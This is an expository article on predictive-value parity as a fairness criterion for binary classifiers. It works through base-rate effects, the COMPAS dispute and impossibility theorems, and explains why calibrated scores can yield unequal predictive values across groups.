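# Positive and negative predictive value as fairness criteria for classifiers, and the noise in their estimates across groups

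## What predictive values measure and what it means for them to be equal

Positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV) measure how often a classifier's predictions are right. A binary classifier, which may be a short checklist or a large machine-learning model, predicts whether a person has or will have some outcome, such as a disease or a loan default. It flags the people for whom it predicts the outcome. The PPV is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and the NPV is the share of unflagged people who do not.

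Doctors have long used predictive values to interpret diagnostic tests. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use them to compare protected groups, which are groups that share a trait, such as race or sex, that decisions should not be based on. Suppose that 70% of the men a classifier flags have the outcome, but only 50% of the women it flags do. A flag is then weaker evidence about a woman than about a man. Some people hold that a fair classifier cannot have such a gap. COMPAS is a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of rearrest. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a survey of fairness definitions, its developer defended it partly by arguing that its PPVs were about equal across races.

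### The four-cell table

Each person in a group falls into one of four cells in a table called a confusion matrix, according to their predicted and actual outcomes.

| | Has the outcome | Does not have the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) |
| **Not flagged** | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) |

With N for the total number of people in the group, the measures are:

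- PPV = TP / (TP + FP)
- NPV = TN / (TN + FN)
- False omission rate (FOR) = FN / (TN + FN), which equals 1 − NPV
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)
- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP)
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / N
- Flag rate = (TP + FP) / N

The denominator of a predictive value is the number of people who received the same prediction, while the denominator of a false positive or false negative rate is the number who had the same outcome. People often confuse the two kinds of measure, and the mistake can be large. A false positive rate of 10% means that 10% of the people without the outcome are flagged, not that 10% of flags are wrong. If people without the outcome vastly outnumber those with it, most flags can be wrong even at that rate.

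Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, call the error rates "conditional procedure error". They call mistakes among people with the same prediction "conditional use error", because a judge or parole board that uses a risk assessment has only the prediction to go on. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, give a hiring example in which a qualified applicant may care most about the chance that a qualified person gets the job, which is the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate). The firm may care most about the chance that a person it hires is qualified, which is the PPV.

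A reported PPV means little unless the reader knows which outcome counts as positive. The positive outcome can be a bad one. Berk and colleagues call a failure on parole a positive because the assessment is meant to detect failure. In lending, either repayment or default can be the positive, and the choice determines which predictive value is called the PPV and which the NPV. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, use an invented loan example in which repayment is the positive. The model predicts that 36 members of an "orange" group will repay, and 28 do. It predicts that 12 members of a "blue" group will repay, and 8 do. The PPVs are therefore 78% for the orange group and 67% for the blue group. Among the people the model expects to default, 12 of 24 orange members and 16 of 28 blue members would, so the NPVs are 50% and 57%. If the lender had coded default as the positive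 and every prediction had stayed the same, the PPVs would have been 50% and 57%, and the blue group would have had the higher PPV.

### How the base rate enters

A classifier's predictive values depend on both its error rates and the base rate of the group. Bayes' theorem relates these quantities, converting the probability of a flag given the outcome into the probability of the outcome given a flag.

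Write π for the base rate. A share π of the group has the outcome, and the classifier flags all of these people except the fraction FNR, so true positives make up (1 − FNR) × π of the group. The remaining share, 1 − π, does not have the outcome, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction FPR of it, so false positives make up FPR × (1 − π). The PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

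PPV = (1 − FNR) π / [ (1 − FNR) π + FPR (1 − π) ]

The same reasoning about unflagged people gives

NPV = (1 − FPR)(1 − π) / [ (1 − FPR)(1 − π) + FNR π ]

A hypothetical classifier flags 80% of the people with the outcome (a false negative rate of 20%) and 10% of the people without it (a false positive rate of 10%). We apply it to two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 10% and 30%.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
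|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 240 |
| False negatives | 20 | 60 |
| False positives | 90 | 70 |
| True negatives | 810 | 630 |
| Flag rate | 17% | 31% |
| PPV | 80/170 = 47% | 240/310 = 77% |
| NPV | 810/830 = 97.6% | 630/690 = 91% |
| FOR | 20/830 = 2.4% | 60/690 = 8.7% |

The classifier treats people with the same outcome identically in both groups, yet a flag is right less than half the time in the first group and more than three quarters of the time in the second. A higher base rate raises the PPV and lowers the NPV. This holds for any fixed pair of error rates strictly between zero and one, and it is easiest to see in odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

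odds of the outcome among flagged people = [ (1 − FNR) / FPR ] × [ π / (1 − π) ]

odds of the outcome among unflagged people = [ FNR / (1 − FPR) ] × [ π / (1 − π) ]

The first factor on each line depends on the classifier and the second on the group's base rate. Raising the base rate from 10% to 30% multiplies the second factor, and therefore the odds of the outcome, by about 3.9 for both flagged and unflagged people. A larger share of flags are then correct, and a larger share of unflagged people have the outcome.

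Berk and colleagues make the same point with hypothetical parolees. Of 1,000 women, 500 fail on parole. The algorithm predicts failure for 300 of those 500 and for 200 of the 500 who succeed, so both error rates are 40% and both predictive values are 60%. For the men, they double the number who fail and change nothing else, which gives 600 true positives, 400 false negatives, 200 false positives and 300 true negatives. The error rates stay at 40%, but the PPV rises to 75% and the NPV falls to 43%, so most of the men predicted to succeed fail. Berk and colleagues remark that if predictions of success make release more likely, some would argue that the errors unfairly favour men.

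A classifier can have a lower NPV in one group even though it improves on chance more in that group, so a lower NPV does not prove that the classifier works less well there. A classifier that flagged people by coin toss would have a PPV equal to the base rate and an NPV equal to one minus the base rate, so its NPV would be high whenever the outcome is rare. In the worked example, random flagging would give an NPV of 90% in the group with a 10% base rate, and the classifier adds under 8 percentage points to that. In the group with a 30% base rate, random flagging would give 70%, and the classifier adds 21 points.

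### PPV parity, NPV parity and predictive parity

The definitions of equality follow directly. For any two protected groups a and b:

- **PPV parity** holds if P(outcome | flagged, group a) = P(outcome | flagged, group b).
- **NPV parity** holds if P(no outcome | not flagged, group a) = P(no outcome | not flagged, group b).
- **Predictive parity** holds if both equalities hold.

The vertical bar means "given". The probabilities refer to the whole population the classifier is used on, and figures from a finite sample will usually differ a little by chance alone. If the classifier flags nobody in a group, that group has no PPV, so the first condition doesn't apply to it. A perfect classifier meets all three conditions because every predictive value is 100%, but parity alone doesn't show that a classifier is good, since two groups in which only 15% of flags are right also have PPV parity.

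Patty and Penn explain that PPV parity in hiring requires the men a firm hires to be as likely to be skilled as the women it hires, and NPV parity requires the same of the men and women it rejects. They add that if PPV parity fails, the employer has a statistical reason to treat men and women differently again in promotion and retention.

The three definitions above come from Patty and Penn, who call the first two "positive predictive parity" and "negative predictive parity". Other authors use different names, and the term "predictive parity" causes the most confusion. Garg and colleagues use it for equal PPVs alone, and cite Chouldechova, Verma and Rubin, and MacCarthy for the same usage. For equality of both values, they cite Mayson's "overall predictive parity", from *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), a law review article on risk assessment, and Berk and colleagues' "conditional use accuracy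 equality", the counterpart of their term for the errors.

Equality of predictive values is a case of a more abstract criterion called "sufficiency," which requires that the outcome be statistically independent of group membership given the prediction. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* explains that for a classifier with only two possible predictions, sufficiency is equivalent to PPV parity and NPV parity together. The term also applies to scores with many values, where sufficiency is close to calibration within groups. Calibration within groups means that in every group, people given a score s have the outcome with frequency s.

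Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) use "predictive parity" in both senses in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. For two-class problems, they define it as equal PPVs and describe it as a relaxation of sufficiency. They then extend it to classifiers with three or more classes by requiring equal precision (another word for PPV) for every class that the classifier can predict. In a two-class problem, this extended version requires equal NPVs as well, and they acknowledge that it is stricter than the original. So a developer who says a product "satisfies predictive parity" may not have compared the NPVs.

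Some reports express the same criteria as error rates. The false discovery rate is one minus the PPV, so equal false discovery rates are equivalent to PPV parity. Equal false omission rates are likewise equivalent to NPV parity, because the false omission rate is one minus the NPV.

### Equal PPVs do not bring equal NPVs

The PPV depends only on flagged people and the NPV only on unflagged people, so groups can have equal PPVs but different NPVs, or the reverse. Three invented groups of 1,000 people illustrate this.

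| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, has the outcome | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Flagged, does not have it | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| Not flagged, has the outcome | 45 | 180 | 30 |
| Not flagged, does not have it | 855 | 720 | 570 |
| Base rate | 10.5% | 24% | 27% |
| Flag rate | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| NPV | 95% | 80% | 95% |

Groups X and Y have PPV parity but not NPV parity. Flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, but an unflagged member of Y is four times as likely to have it as an unflagged member of X. If the flag brings help, such as a follow-up appointment or a place on a support programme, this difference is a serious problem for Y, and an audit of PPV alone would miss it.

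The reverse case occurs in Berk and colleagues' parole example. They adjust the algorithm for the men so that it catches 800 of the 1,000 failures instead of 600. The men's NPV rises to 60%, equal to the women's, but their PPV also rises to 80%, even further above the women's 60%.

Groups X and Z have predictive parity in full, although their base rates are far apart. One identity explains how that can be:

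base rate = flag rate × PPV + (1 − flag rate) × FOR

The two terms count the people with the outcome who are flagged and those who are not. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FOR, any difference in their base rates must come from a difference in their flag rates. Here the classifier flags 40% of group Z and 10% of group X. So when base rates differ, a classifier with equal PPV and equal FOR across groups cannot also have equal flag rates.

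PPV parity alone is less demanding. Garg and colleagues show that a classifier can have equal PPVs and equal flag rates across groups with unequal base rates, provided that its true positive rates are inversely proportional to the base rates. Groups X and Y meet this condition, since the base rate in Y is about 2.3 times that in X, and the classifier flags 57% of the people with the outcome in X but only 25% in Y. Garg and colleagues note that such a classifier is much less useful when the base rates are far apart, because it must miss most of the people with the outcome in one of the groups.

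### Stating a gap as a difference or as a ratio

Real classifiers almost never have exactly equal predictive values, so auditors need to measure how unequal they are. Grazioso and colleagues use the largest absolute difference between any two groups, and they report that practitioners commonly accept a model if this difference falls below a chosen tolerance. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), whose paper *Aequitas* presents a software toolkit for bias audits, divide each group's predictive value by that of a reference group and count the result as fair if the ratio lies between a chosen number τ and 1/τ. Their example is τ = 0.8, which allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.25.

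A difference has one convenient property. Two groups' NPVs differ by exactly as many percentage points as their FORs do, so it does not matter which of the two an auditor reports. Ratios lack this property, and near the top of the scale the discrepancy is large. Compare two classifiers, each applied to the same two groups:

| | NPV, first group | NPV, second group | Difference | Ratio of NPVs (second to first) | Ratio of FORs (second to first) |
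|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 99% | 97% | 2 points | 0.98 | 3.0 |
| Classifier Q | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 0.94 | 1.5 |

Q is more unequal by the difference, but P is more unequal by the ratio of FORs, since under P unflagged members of the second group have the outcome three times as often as unflagged members of the first. Q is also more unequal by the ratio of NPVs, but that ratio is close to 1 for both classifiers. With the 0.8 band, both classifiers pass if the auditor divides NPVs and fail if the auditor divides FORs. Any two NPVs of 80% or more pass the NPV test because their ratio cannot fall below 0.8, which makes the test close to worthless for a rare outcome.

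The better way to state the gap depends on what it is meant to show. The difference in FORs reflects how many people are affected. Per 1,000 unflagged people in each group, the second group has 20 more missed cases than the first under P and 50 more under Q. The ratio compares individuals' risks, and a threefold risk may point to a fault in the classifier even if few people are harmed. The safest practice is to publish each group's FOR so that readers can calculate both.

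The threshold of 0.8 is also somewhat questionable. It resembles the "four-fifths rule" in American employment practice, which compares selection rates, the equivalent of flag rates. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and calls it a crude test even for that purpose. The rule's use on selection rates is no reason to think that 0.8 suits false omission rates.

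With more than two groups, the choice of reference group can also change the result. Suppose three groups have FORs of 4%, 5% and 6%. If the auditor uses the second group as the reference, the ratios are 0.8 and 1.2, and the classifier passes. With the first group as the reference, the third group's ratio would be 1.5, and the classifier would fail.

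## The conflict with equal error rates, and the COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Both sides analysed the same records from one Florida county and agreed on most of the figures, but they disagreed about whether to judge the tool by its error rates or its predictive values. By the end of the year, several groups of researchers had proved that no imperfect tool could have both equal error rates and equal predictive values for the two groups, because their rearrest rates differed.

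### The error rates that ProPublica compared

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept only those scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, an imperfect measure of new crime. The reporters counted both medium and high scores as flags because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores.

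| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| Flag rate | 2,174/3,696 = 59% | 854/2,454 = 35% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
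| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| PPV | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |
| NPV | 990/1,522 = 65% | 1,139/1,600 = 71% |

The charge of bias was based on the two error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

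Northpointe objected that merging medium with high scores inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answered that the disparity was "starker" when only high scores counted as flags. Under that definition, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The change raised the ratio between the two rates from about two to one to about three to one, but reduced the difference from 21 percentage points to 11.

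Northpointe also accused ProPublica of neglecting base rates. The reporters replied by citing a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjustment for criminal history, age, gender and whether the person was later arrested again. But a regression that holds the later outcome fixed still compares error rates, only with additional controls, so it gives no reason to prefer error rates to predictive values.

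### Northpointe's case for predictive values

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* criticizes statistics that "did not take into account the different base rates" of the two groups. The company called false positive and false negative rates "model errors" and contrasted them with "target population errors", which are one minus the predictive values. Berk and colleagues draw a matching distinction between procedure error and use error for the same reason, which is that a judge has only the score to go on.

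The groups look much more alike by predictive value, with PPVs of 63% and 59% and NPVs of 65% and 71%. Northpointe treated both gaps as parity and concluded that its scales were "equally accurate for blacks and whites". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, agreed that COMPAS satisfies PPV parity at the cut-offs of interest. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp instead defended COMPAS on its calibration, which is a different property.

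COMPAS does not exactly meet Northpointe's criterion, because its NPVs differ between the groups. Of the defendants it rated low risk, 35% of the Black defendants had a new arrest, against 29% of the white defendants, though some of that gap may be chance. The direction of the gaps still helps Northpointe's case, because Black defendants had new arrests more often than white defendants with the same rating, whether or not COMPAS had flagged them. Taken at face value, this means that COMPAS understated Black defendants' risk of rearrest relative to white defendants', which is the opposite of what ProPublica alleged. That reading is misleading if the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct.

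ProPublica also tried to compare the groups by predictive value, as Northpointe did, but made a mistake. It calculated likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and inferred that a white defendant with a higher score "is more likely to recidivate" than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite. Multiplying each ratio by the group's overall odds of a new arrest, 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, gives odds of 1.70 and 1.45 among those with higher scores, equivalent to the PPVs of 63% and 59%. A higher score raises the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but their overall odds are lower.

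A similar error appears in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, a follow-up article from December 2016. It states that white defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with comparably low scores. In fact they were less likely to, with a false omission rate of 29%, compared with 35% for Black defendants. The error seems to come from confusing these rates with the false negative rates, which were 48% for white defendants and 28% for Black defendants.

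### Violent crime, and women and men

COMPAS has a separate score for the risk of violent crime. ProPublica's counts for it give the following rates.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 443/3,178 = 14% | 206/2,265 = 9% |
| False positive rate | 1,043/2,735 = 38% | 380/2,059 = 18% |
| False negative rate | 170/443 = 38% | 129/206 = 63% |
| PPV | 273/1,316 = 21% | 77/457 = 17% |
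| NPV | 1,692/1,862 = 91% | 1,679/1,808 = 93% |

The pattern for violent crime is the same as for crime in general, with wide gaps in the error rates and narrow ones in the predictive values. But about four in five violent-crime flags were wrong in both groups, so near-parity in PPV is not much of a point in the tool's favor. The PPVs differ by 4 points on both scales, but that gap is proportionally larger for violent crime, where the ratio of the two PPVs is 1.23, compared with 1.07 for crime in general.

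The largest gap in predictive values that ProPublica reported was between women and men. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, an estimated 47.5% had reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. This PPV gap of nearly 14 points is more than three times the gap between Black and white defendants, although that gap was measured at a different cut-off. ProPublica also found that women were 19% more likely than men to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for the same factors as before. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. A county that relied on Northpointe's criterion of equal predictive values would therefore have had good reason to change how it scored women.

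### Why equal PPVs and unequal base rates force unequal error rates

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' findings were connected. The connection comes from counting false positives in two ways. In a group of N people with base rate π, the classifier flags (1 − FNR)πN of the people with the outcome. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, then there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive, so the number of false positives is

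FP = [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)πN

The false positive rate divides this number by the (1 − π)N people who do not have the outcome:

FPR = [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate. The last two factors are then equal, so the ratio of the groups' false positive rates equals the ratio of their first factors, which are the odds of the outcome in each group. For COMPAS, these odds are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. A tool with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates for these defendants would therefore need a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants.

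The actual ratio was 1.91, and the identity splits it into three parts:

1.91 = 1.63 (base rates) × 0.85 (PPVs) × 1.38 (false negative rates)

The slightly higher PPV for Black defendants narrowed the gap in false positive rates. If the PPVs had been equal and the false negative rates unchanged, the ratio of those rates would have risen to about 2.2.

The same count for unflagged people gives a mirror image for the NPV. There are (1 − NPV)/NPV false negatives for every true negative, and so

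FNR = [(1 − π) / π] × [(1 − NPV) / NPV] × (1 − FPR)

If two groups have equal NPVs and equal false positive rates, the group with the lower base rate must have the higher false negative rate. Equal PPVs and equal NPVs therefore each conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ.

PPV parity leaves open which error rate differs between groups. A classifier could have equal PPVs and equal false positive rates for the COMPAS defendants if its true positive rate for Black defendants were only 61% of the rate for white defendants. Among defendants who are later arrested again, it would then miss a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. Whether that is better or worse for Black defendants as a group depends on what happens to people who are flagged.

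### When the conflict disappears

Equal base rates remove the conflict, because the first factor is then the same in both groups. A classifier can then have equal PPVs and equal error rates, but this is not guaranteed. Perfect prediction also removes the conflict, though for PPV parity alone it is enough that no flag is ever wrong. The PPV is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the false negative rates can be equal at any level. The NPVs would still differ unless the false negative rate were also zero.

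Base rates can change, because people may behave differently once they know how a classifier will treat them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models this response and proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold if the designer can also choose the stakes, meaning what a person gains or loses from a decision. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so an imperfect classifier can satisfy both criteria only if people's responses make the groups' base rates equal. The stakes may have to differ between groups, which is another kind of inequality.

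Without such a change, making error rates more equal across groups makes predictive values less equal, and vice versa. ProPublica reported in a follow-up article that Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward County scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants but rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, which widened the gap from 4 points to 10. Bayes' theorem gives a similar result. With the white defendants' error rates and a base rate of 51%, Black defendants would have a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 60%, compared with an NPV of 71% for white defendants.

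### Full predictive parity fixes the flag rates

PPV parity leaves a designer some freedom, since either error rate can absorb the difference. Requiring NPV parity as well removes it. Recall that a group's base rate equals its flag rate × PPV + (1 − flag rate) × FOR. Solving for the flag rate gives a formula that Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use to construct classifiers with full predictive parity:

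flag rate = (base rate − FOR) / (PPV − FOR)

Once the designer has chosen a common PPV and a common FOR, each group's base rate determines what fraction of its members the classifier must flag, and therefore its false positive and false negative rates. In COMPAS, the PPV is close to 0.6 and the FOR is close to 0.3.

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (0.51 − 0.3)/0.3 = 70% | (0.39 − 0.3)/0.3 = 30% |
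| False positive rate | 0.70 × 0.4/0.49 = 57% | 0.30 × 0.4/0.61 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 0.30 × 0.3/0.51 = 18% | 0.70 × 0.3/0.39 = 54% |

All these gaps are wider than the ones ProPublica criticised. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 45% and 23%. If Northpointe had fully met its own criterion at this level of accuracy, its tool would have had much more unequal error rates.

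The difference in flag rates is the difference in base rates divided by PPV − FOR. A more accurate classifier has a larger PPV − FOR, so its flag rates differ less. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FOR of 0.1, the flag rates would be 51% and 36%, and the false positive rates 10% and 6%. But PPV − FOR cannot exceed 1, so the difference in flag rates can never be smaller than the difference in base rates.

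Benger and Ligett also ask how close to equal error rates a classifier with full predictive parity can come. For each person, they compare the flag rate among people with the same outcome and group with the flag rate among everyone with the same outcome, then average the differences. The average is zero when error rates are equal. It is about 10 points for the real COMPAS flags and about 17 for the classifier in the table, with groups of the same relative size. They prove that for any given overall flag rate, this average is smallest when the PPV is as high as the scores and parity allow. In their experiments, the parity classifier with the smallest average was often nearly as accurate as the most accurate one.

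### The same conflict for scores

COMPAS produces ten scores, and a yes-or-no flag discards some of that information. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a similar conflict exists for scores that represent probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the negative class, which means that people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
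- Balance for the positive class, which means the same for people with the outcome.

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Their argument is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. If 100 people each have a score of 0.3, for instance, 30 of them have the outcome. The average score in the group is therefore its base rate, π. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

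(1 − π)x + πy = π, which rearranges to x = [π / (1 − π)] × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If π differs between the groups, the equation can hold in both only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with the outcome then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that a binary classifier is a special case with two scores, where each score is the share of people with that prediction who have the outcome. Calibration within groups then means full predictive parity, and the balance conditions mean equal error rates. Chouldechova's result requires only PPV parity, which is a weaker assumption for binary classifiers. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers scores of any kind, whether an algorithm or a panel of human experts assigns them.

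### How far approximate versions can coexist

Nobody in the COMPAS dispute demanded exact equality, so it matters whether the conflict remains when small differences are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the three conditions hold to within a small error, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and the approximation becomes exact as the error shrinks to zero. *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* (2017) similarly shows that a classifier can have approximate predictive parity and approximately equal error rates only in settings close to the trivial ones, at a distance at most proportional to the tolerance. Neither result rules out meeting the criteria to within, say, 5 percentage points when base rates differ by 12.

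Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners work with such tolerances. The paper fixes the base rates and the largest acceptable differences between groups, then maps which combinations of rates remain possible. With a small margin, many combinations nearly equalise the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the PPV, even when base rates differ moderately. In experiments on five real datasets, they also found models that nearly equalised all three, and found more of them when the number of people to select was small.

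An invented pair of groups, each with 1,000 people, illustrates why small numbers of flags help.

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 214 | 156 |
| False negatives | 296 | 234 |
| False positives | 39 | 31 |
| True negatives | 451 | 579 |
| False positive rate | 8% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 58% | 60% |
| PPV | 85% | 83% |
| NPV | 60% | 71% |

The false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs all differ by 3 points or less, but the conflict remains. The false positive rate is still about 1.6 times as high in one group as in the other, and it passes as nearly equal only because both rates are low and the auditor measures the difference rather than the ratio. The NPVs, which are not among the three measures, differ by 11 points. This is almost as large as the difference in base rates, because when a classifier flags few people, those it doesn't flag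 are much like the population they came from. Bell and colleagues' finding is useful to someone who cares about those three measures and can accept a tolerance in points, but much less useful to someone who wants full predictive parity.

Real scores may also fall well short of what the arithmetic permits. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, derives minimum gaps for scores that meet two conditions. People with the same score must have the outcome equally often in both groups, with higher scores meaning higher risk, and the group with the higher base rate must be more over-represented the higher the score. Then, wherever the cut-off lies, at least one of two things is true:

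- The ratio of the false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of the base rates.
- The ratio of the false positive rates is at least as large as the ratio of the shares of people without the outcome.

Camp finds that the COMPAS scores approximately meet both conditions. For the defendants in the first table, this means either that white defendants' false negative rate is at least 1.31 times that of Black defendants, or that Black defendants' false positive rate is at least 1.25 times that of white defendants. At ProPublica's cut-off, the ratios were 1.70 and 1.91, both above these minimums. Moving the cut-off could have changed the size of the gaps, but any single cut-off for everyone would have left at least one of them.

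### No finite checklist certifies fairness

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that meeting every criterion on a finite list cannot establish that a classifier is fair. This holds even if the list is chosen to avoid conflicts between criteria, and even when base rates are equal.

Some fairness criteria compare an average between two groups. Equal flag rates are an example, since a flag rate is the average of a quantity that is 1 for flagged people and 0 for everyone else. The difference between the two groups' data can be represented as a vector, δ, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction in that space. A classifier meets a criterion when the criterion's direction is at right angles to δ. Even if a classifier meets every criterion on a finite list, it will fail a criterion that points along δ if the groups' data differ at all.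 Adding that criterion to the list does not help, because for any longer finite list there are again groups that differ and still pass.

Error rates fit this framework if the averages are taken among people with the same outcome. Predictive values are harder to handle because they are ratios of averages. Matsui Smola and Smola expand such a criterion into a series of terms built from differences between averages, and the same argument applies if the series involves only finitely many differences.

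The theorem also leads back to the older conflicts. An infinite list can be rich enough to leave no difference in the scores unchecked. One such list certifies that scores have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, which is the counterpart for scores of equal error rates. Another certifies that each score means the same in both groups, which is sufficiency. When base rates differ, only a perfect score passes both lists. With a finite number m of well-chosen error-rate criteria, a calibrated score must come close to perfection as m grows. The average distance between a person's score and their outcome (0 or 1) can be at most

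1 / [√(m + 1) × difference in base rates]

This bound is weak for short lists. With the 12-point difference in the COMPAS data, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, until the list has about 70 criteria.

How much the theorem matters for a dispute like the one over COMPAS depends on which differences between groups count as unfair. In Matsui Smola and Smola's framework, any difference in the groups' data violates some criterion, but that criterion may compare something morally irrelevant, such as the average length of defendants' surnames. They acknowledge that a finite list can certify equality on a limited class of criteria, such as all combinations of a fixed set of features. The theorem is therefore not a problem for an auditor who can defend a short list as covering everything that matters in a particular use. The auditor has to base that defence on an argument about the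 use, because passing the list doesn't show that the list is complete.

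## Why calibrated scores can give unequal predictive values

Many classifiers give each person a score, which estimates the probability that the person has the outcome, and then flag everyone whose score is above a threshold. Even when the scores are exactly right, so that a score of 0.6 means a 60% probability in every group, a single threshold can produce unequal predictive values across groups, and it often does.

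### Calibration is about scores, predictive parity about flags

Calibration within groups requires that, for each score s, a share s of the people with that score have the outcome in every group. Predictive parity instead applies to the two predictions, positive and negative, that result from thresholding the scores. A positive prediction includes everyone above the threshold, and calibration does not restrict how those people are distributed across the scores.

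Take a score with three possible values, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, that is calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. The classifier flags everyone who scores above 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.2 | 500 people | 500 people |
| Score 0.6 | 400 people | 100 people |
| Score 0.9 | 100 people | 400 people |
| Base rate | 43% | 52% |
| Flagged, has the outcome | 240 + 90 = 330 | 60 + 360 = 420 |
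| PPV | 330/500 = 66% | 420/500 = 84% |
| NPV | 400/500 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% |

The PPVs differ by 18 points, even though the threshold and the meaning of each score are the same in both groups, because most flagged members of A score 0.6 and most flagged members of B score 0.9. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018) prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that when scores are calibrated, a group's PPV is the average score of its flagged members, and its FOR is the average score of its unflagged members. The NPVs match here only because every unflagged person has the same score.

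The base rates of A and B differ, but PPVs can differ even when base rates are equal. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another's bunch around 0.5 (with density 6s(1 − s), an example from Canetti and colleagues). Both base rates are 50%. With a threshold of 0.5, the PPV and NPV are both 75% in the first group and both 69% in the second, where the score separates people less sharply.

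Other fairness criteria still hold after thresholding. If people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, then any rule that uses only the score gives both groups equal error rates. Benger and Ligett point out that sufficiency lacks this property. Sufficiency is a condition on outcomes given the output, and merging several scores into one flag changes the output.

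If the same scores occur in both groups, flagging only people with the highest score equalises the PPVs. In the example, both PPVs are then 90%, but the classifier flags only 10% of A and 40% of B, and the FORs are 38% and 27%. Canetti and colleagues show that no other single threshold is guaranteed to equalise the PPVs. They also show that for some calibrated scores, no rule based on the score and group membership can equalise them. For example, if a model gives every member of a group the group's base rate as a score, the PPV will equal the base rate whichever members the classifier flags, so groups with different base rates will have different PPVs.

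### Infra-marginality and outcome tests

Economists identified this difficulty long before software was audited for fairness, and they call it the problem of infra-marginality. The risk of people with scores right at the threshold shows how strict the threshold is. But the PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold, including people whom a much stricter rule would also flag. So a difference in PPV between groups may come from different thresholds, or from the same threshold applied to groups with different distributions of risk.

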